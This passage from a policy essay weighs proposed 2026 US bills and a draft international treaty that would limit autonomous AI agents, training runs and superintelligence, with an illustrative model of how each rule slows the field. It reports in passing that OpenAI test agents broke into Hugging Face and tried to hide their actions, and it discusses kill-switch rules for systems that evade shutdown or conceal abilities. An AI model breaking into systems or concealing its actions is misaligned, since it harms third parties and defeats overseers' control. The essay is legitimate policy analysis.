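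A developer can move an agent between these levels by changing its instructions and interface, without training a new model. This makes a ban on highly autonomous agents hard to write. A ban on models that could run without approval would cover nearly every capable model, including those that people supervise closely. If the ban covered only agents that do run without approval, the same model would be legal or illegal depending on a setting that the customer may be able to change.

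A rule requiring approval would also have to specify who must give it. As the essay uses the term, an agent's "user" can be another AI agent, so a company could satisfy a "user approval" rule without involving a person. Even a human approver may routinely approve requests without reading them.

Autonomy alone is also a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but almost harmless. An agent that has many powerful tools and regularly asks for advice is less autonomous but could do far more damage.

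Where an agent runs also matters. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier American bill, defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A deployment rule with this definition would not cover agents that a company runs for its own research, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an OpenAI test.

### What the 2026 bills would halt

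The broadest American proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently prohibit building or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After the pause, companies would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell such systems. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty" (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

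The sponsors narrowed their main definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. The first definition covered AI that could match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the second covers only AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The change could determine whether existing products are legal. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people across most kinds of thinking.

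Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. OpenAI's agents had already tried to hide their actions, so this clause might affect current models sooner than the ban on superintelligence.

Other politicians want to halt AI that improves itself. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves or change their own objectives or shutdown controls until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes further measures, such as licences for training, independent auditors inside every leading laboratory and criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards. On 7 December, a California senator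 introduced a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only have a federal centre track how far AI systems are automating AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, without immediately halting any of them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to take these steps if a system evaded shutdown, concealed its abilities, or caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop.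 Fines could reach $20 million a day, which would equal the smallest covered company's yearly AI revenue in 25 days.

Some supporters expect the Kill Switch Act to speed up AI. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He expects developers with reliable controls to release agents faster and win more customers. There is only weak evidence for the similar claim that strict rules attracted biotechnology companies to Cambridge, Massachusetts.

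None of these bills plainly forbids running an agent without human approval. Such a ban would be the nearest legal equivalent to what Mitchell and colleagues want. The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with agents directly, but Common Dreams notes that its guidelines would be voluntary.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft agreement for the United States and China to lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing AI.

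The upper limit is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The draft would prohibit a new training run of that size, but the Sanders–Casar pause would not cover it.

To check compliance, governments would track the specialised chips used for AI and require any group with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore hide a small run on unmonitored chips, but would struggle to hide a large one.

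Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also say governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

| Proposal | When the halt would end | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The ban would be permanent; the pause would end once the new department had its staff and rules | Introduced 23 September | Stan |
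| Human Control Over AI Act | When safeguards exist and an agency approves | Khanna released a summary in September | Stan |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No halt without a government order | Introduced 23 July | Office of Rep. Ted Lieu |
| California moratorium | Temporary | Introduced 7 December | KTVU |
| Draft international agreement | When developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly after decades | No government has adopted it | Scher and colleagues |

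Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the Sanders–Casar bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Any federal bill not passed before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both houses in November and could reintroduce the bills, but President Trump could veto them. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

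### Compliance and money

The scientists' pauses of 1974 and 2012 held partly because few groups could do the work. Few groups can train the most advanced AI models, either. Khanna's proposed agency would concentrate on four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

But the scientists who paused gave up little, while an AI company that had to stop offering unattended agents would lose much of what it hopes to sell. No laboratory stopped in response to the 2023 letter, and Anthropic chose to delay one training run by six weeks. A broad limit on agents would probably need penalties.

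Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". Biotechnology is a partial exception, since companies in the 1970s followed guidelines that the government could not enforce against them. Legislators were considering stricter rules at the time, so the threat of a law may have encouraged companies to comply.

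Employees of AI companies might report cheating, and several, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. The resident auditors Khanna proposes would give that informal check a legal basis.

A law would also give companies much more warning than a scientists' letter. The Sanders–Casar pause would start as soon as it became law, but Congress might debate it for months. A company could begin a large training run early to finish it before the vote, much as the United States hurried its nuclear tests in 1958.

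Cutting public funding would achieve little, because investors and customers pay for most advanced AI. Donors and states could afford to replace the grants that American stem cell researchers lost in 2001, but few donors could replace the income of a company that spends $100 million or more on computing power for one model. A rule that reduced that kind of income could therefore have a more lasting effect than the stem cell policy did.

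### Markets and relocation

Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops is the best precedent for reducing the private income from a technology. Field trials of the crops fell sharply, although they were still legal. If the United States and Europe closed their markets to unattended agents, developers would have less reason to improve the agents.

However, demand for AI is much stronger than it was for the crops. Many businesses want agents because nobody has to supervise them. AI companies also use agents in their own research, which a sales ban would not affect.

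A ban would also be harder to enforce, because website operators often cannot tell whether a person approved an agent's request. Enforcement would depend largely on users' honesty, much as a ban on gene-edited crops with small mutations depends on breeders' honesty.

People might get around a rule against unattended agents by moving only the easiest step abroad, as John Zhang's fertility clinic did when it moved part of its procedure to Mexico. Training the model, which is the difficult step, would remain legal at home. The rule would forbid only letting the model act without approval, which is easy and which a customer could do through a foreign service.

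Downloadable models make this easier still. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate a multi-step agent with a loop that keeps running steps until the model's output ends it. Real agents need more code than that, but building one takes far less effort than training a model. A developer's kill switch can stop a model running on the developer's own computers, but not a copy that someone else has downloaded. In this respect a downloadable model resembles an embryonic stem cell line, which can supply many laboratories once one has created it.

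Large training runs are much harder to move because they need a great deal of electricity and thousands of expensive chips, from a supply chain that few companies control. But a state moratorium such as California's would be the easiest to avoid, because a company could use a data centre in another state without moving its staff.

### Publicity and new entrants

Publicity should matter less for autonomous agents than it did for biological weapons. Al-Qaeda's leaders said that Western warnings had drawn their attention to those weapons, but people already know that autonomous agents are useful without a Senate bill to alert them. Axios mentions critics who see talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of hype for the industry. Even if they are right, one more warning is unlikely to attract much money to a field that is already heavily funded.

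A rule on AI agents would probably attract more serious competition than the prohibitions on embryo editing did. The embryo-editing companies were few, poorly funded and slow, while rivals in AI already have money, chips and skilled staff. The interviews about stem cells in China, India and Brazil are a closer match, because people there said American reluctance had given their countries an opening.

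Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. In both cases the technology would still arrive later than it would have without a pause, unless the pause made rivals work faster than they would have anyway.

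A government that suspects cheating could have reason to work faster. Soviet officials apparently had this suspicion when they expanded their biological weapons programme. An AI treaty without inspections could cause a similar race, and Trump's claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" suggests that governments think the stakes are high.

### Two hypothetical rules

The formula for relative pace can show how a deployment rule differs from a training rule. Here "activity" means worldwide progress on highly autonomous agents, and all the numbers are illustrative.

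The first rule forbids American companies to deploy agents that act without human approval. Suppose it covers 60 per cent of activity, but 30 per cent of that continues because people approve actions without looking or ignore the rule. Of the work that stops, 70 per cent moves to foreign services and downloadable models. The second rule forbids large training runs in the United States. Suppose it covers 30 per cent of activity, because research on better methods continues. Compliance is 95 per cent because officials can count chips, and 20 per cent of the stopped work moves elsewhere. Suppose also that each rule attracts new activity equal to 5 per cent of the original total.

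| Illustrative input or result | Deployment rule | Training rule |
|---|---|---|
| s, share covered | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| c, compliance | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| r, fraction relocated | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| e, new activity | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Activity lost, s·c·(1 − r) | 0.126 | 0.228 |
| Relative pace | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The training rule slows the field more than the deployment rule does, although it covers half as much. Whether a rule can speed the field up at all depends on the new activity, e. With these inputs, e would have to exceed 0.126 for the deployment rule to speed it up and 0.228 for the training rule.

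The more of the stopped work relocates, the less new activity is needed to push the relative pace above 1. If 90 per cent of that work moved under the deployment rule, the loss would shrink to 0.042, and new activity of 0.05 would push the relative pace just above 1.

No biotechnology study provides a usable value of e for AI. The most important unknown is whether China would increase its effort because the United States had stopped, or just carry out its existing plans.

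### Would limits slow the most dangerous agents?

Supporters of limits can argue that the most dangerous agents need the most capable models, and that only a few companies can train those. If those companies stop training stronger models, nobody will have one to run without supervision. Their data centres are expensive and conspicuous, so a government could check on them far more easily than anyone could check on molecular biologists in 1974. The European crop moratorium also shows that a legal halt can last for years when companies need official permission.

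Opponents can reply that a limit on the size of training runs becomes less effective as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in about 15 months. The Sanders–Casar pause would no longer cover it unless officials lowered the threshold, and eventually smaller companies could afford to train it.

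The draft agreement tries to prevent this by restricting research as well, but dangerous ideas are much harder to track than chips. Regulators would also have to decide in advance which ideas might lead to superintelligence, just as American funding agencies had to guess which virus experiments might produce a more dangerous pathogen.

### Or hand them to less careful developers?

Critics of limits can also argue that a rule would increase the danger even if it slowed the field. Under the illustrative deployment rule, law-abiding American companies stop work equal to 0.42 of the field's total. Work equal to 0.294 moves elsewhere and new work adds 0.05, so the field slows to 92 per cent of its normal pace. Suppose all of the moved and new work, 0.344 in total, goes to less careful developers. The overall danger then rises if each unit of their work is more than 1.22 times as dangerous as a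 unit of the work that stopped (0.42 divided by 0.344).

This is a serious objection to a deployment rule in one country, because a developer would not have to be much more careless to cross that line. It is weaker against the training rule, where less careful developers gain only 0.107 while others stop 0.285. Their work would have to be about 2.7 times as dangerous for the objection to hold.

Supporters can reply that some of the work would move to equally careful developers. They can also question how careful the leading companies are, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI. And if the leaders paused, less careful developers would have weaker models to copy.

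This argument is hard to settle without knowing how much safer the leading companies' agents are than everyone else's. It would help to compare serious incidents per million hours of unattended work across companies and downloadable models. Several bills would provide some of this data by requiring companies to report incidents, but developers outside the law's reach would not have to report theirs.

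### Designing a limit

A narrow limit is easier to obey. The pauses of 1974 and 2012 covered only a few experiments, and they apparently held. The broader American order of 2025 on pathogen research also stopped work on tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Khanna's ban on models that change their own shutdown controls is fairly narrow, and most companies could obey it without giving up their main products. But the narrow pauses in biology hardly slowed their fields, so a rule like this might prevent some accidents without providing much extra time.

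A temporary halt needs an ending that does not depend on a body that may never do its job. American IVF researchers lost access to federal money when the government let an ethics board lapse, and the 2014 pause on virus research dragged on while officials wrote a new policy. The Sanders–Casar pause has the same weakness, because it would continue until a department that does not yet exist was fully staffed and had written its rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by rushing out weak rules. A fixed end date at least forces legislators to vote again, although Switzerland's repeated extensions show that it does not guarantee an end.

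Inspection matters most when rival governments are involved. The Soviet Union could violate the Biological Weapons Convention fairly safely because there were no routine inspections. Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each check compliance independently, using inspectors at data centres, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services. These checks should work better for large training runs than for small experiments or agents that people run on their own computers.

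Control of a scarce input can make up for some of these gaps. Scarce laboratory supplies briefly did this for the 1974 pause, and chips, on which the draft agreement depends, could do it for AI. Sanders has also proposed stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on AI's dangers. His bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), went to a committee in March. Because it targets new construction, companies could continue to train models and run agents in their existing data centres.
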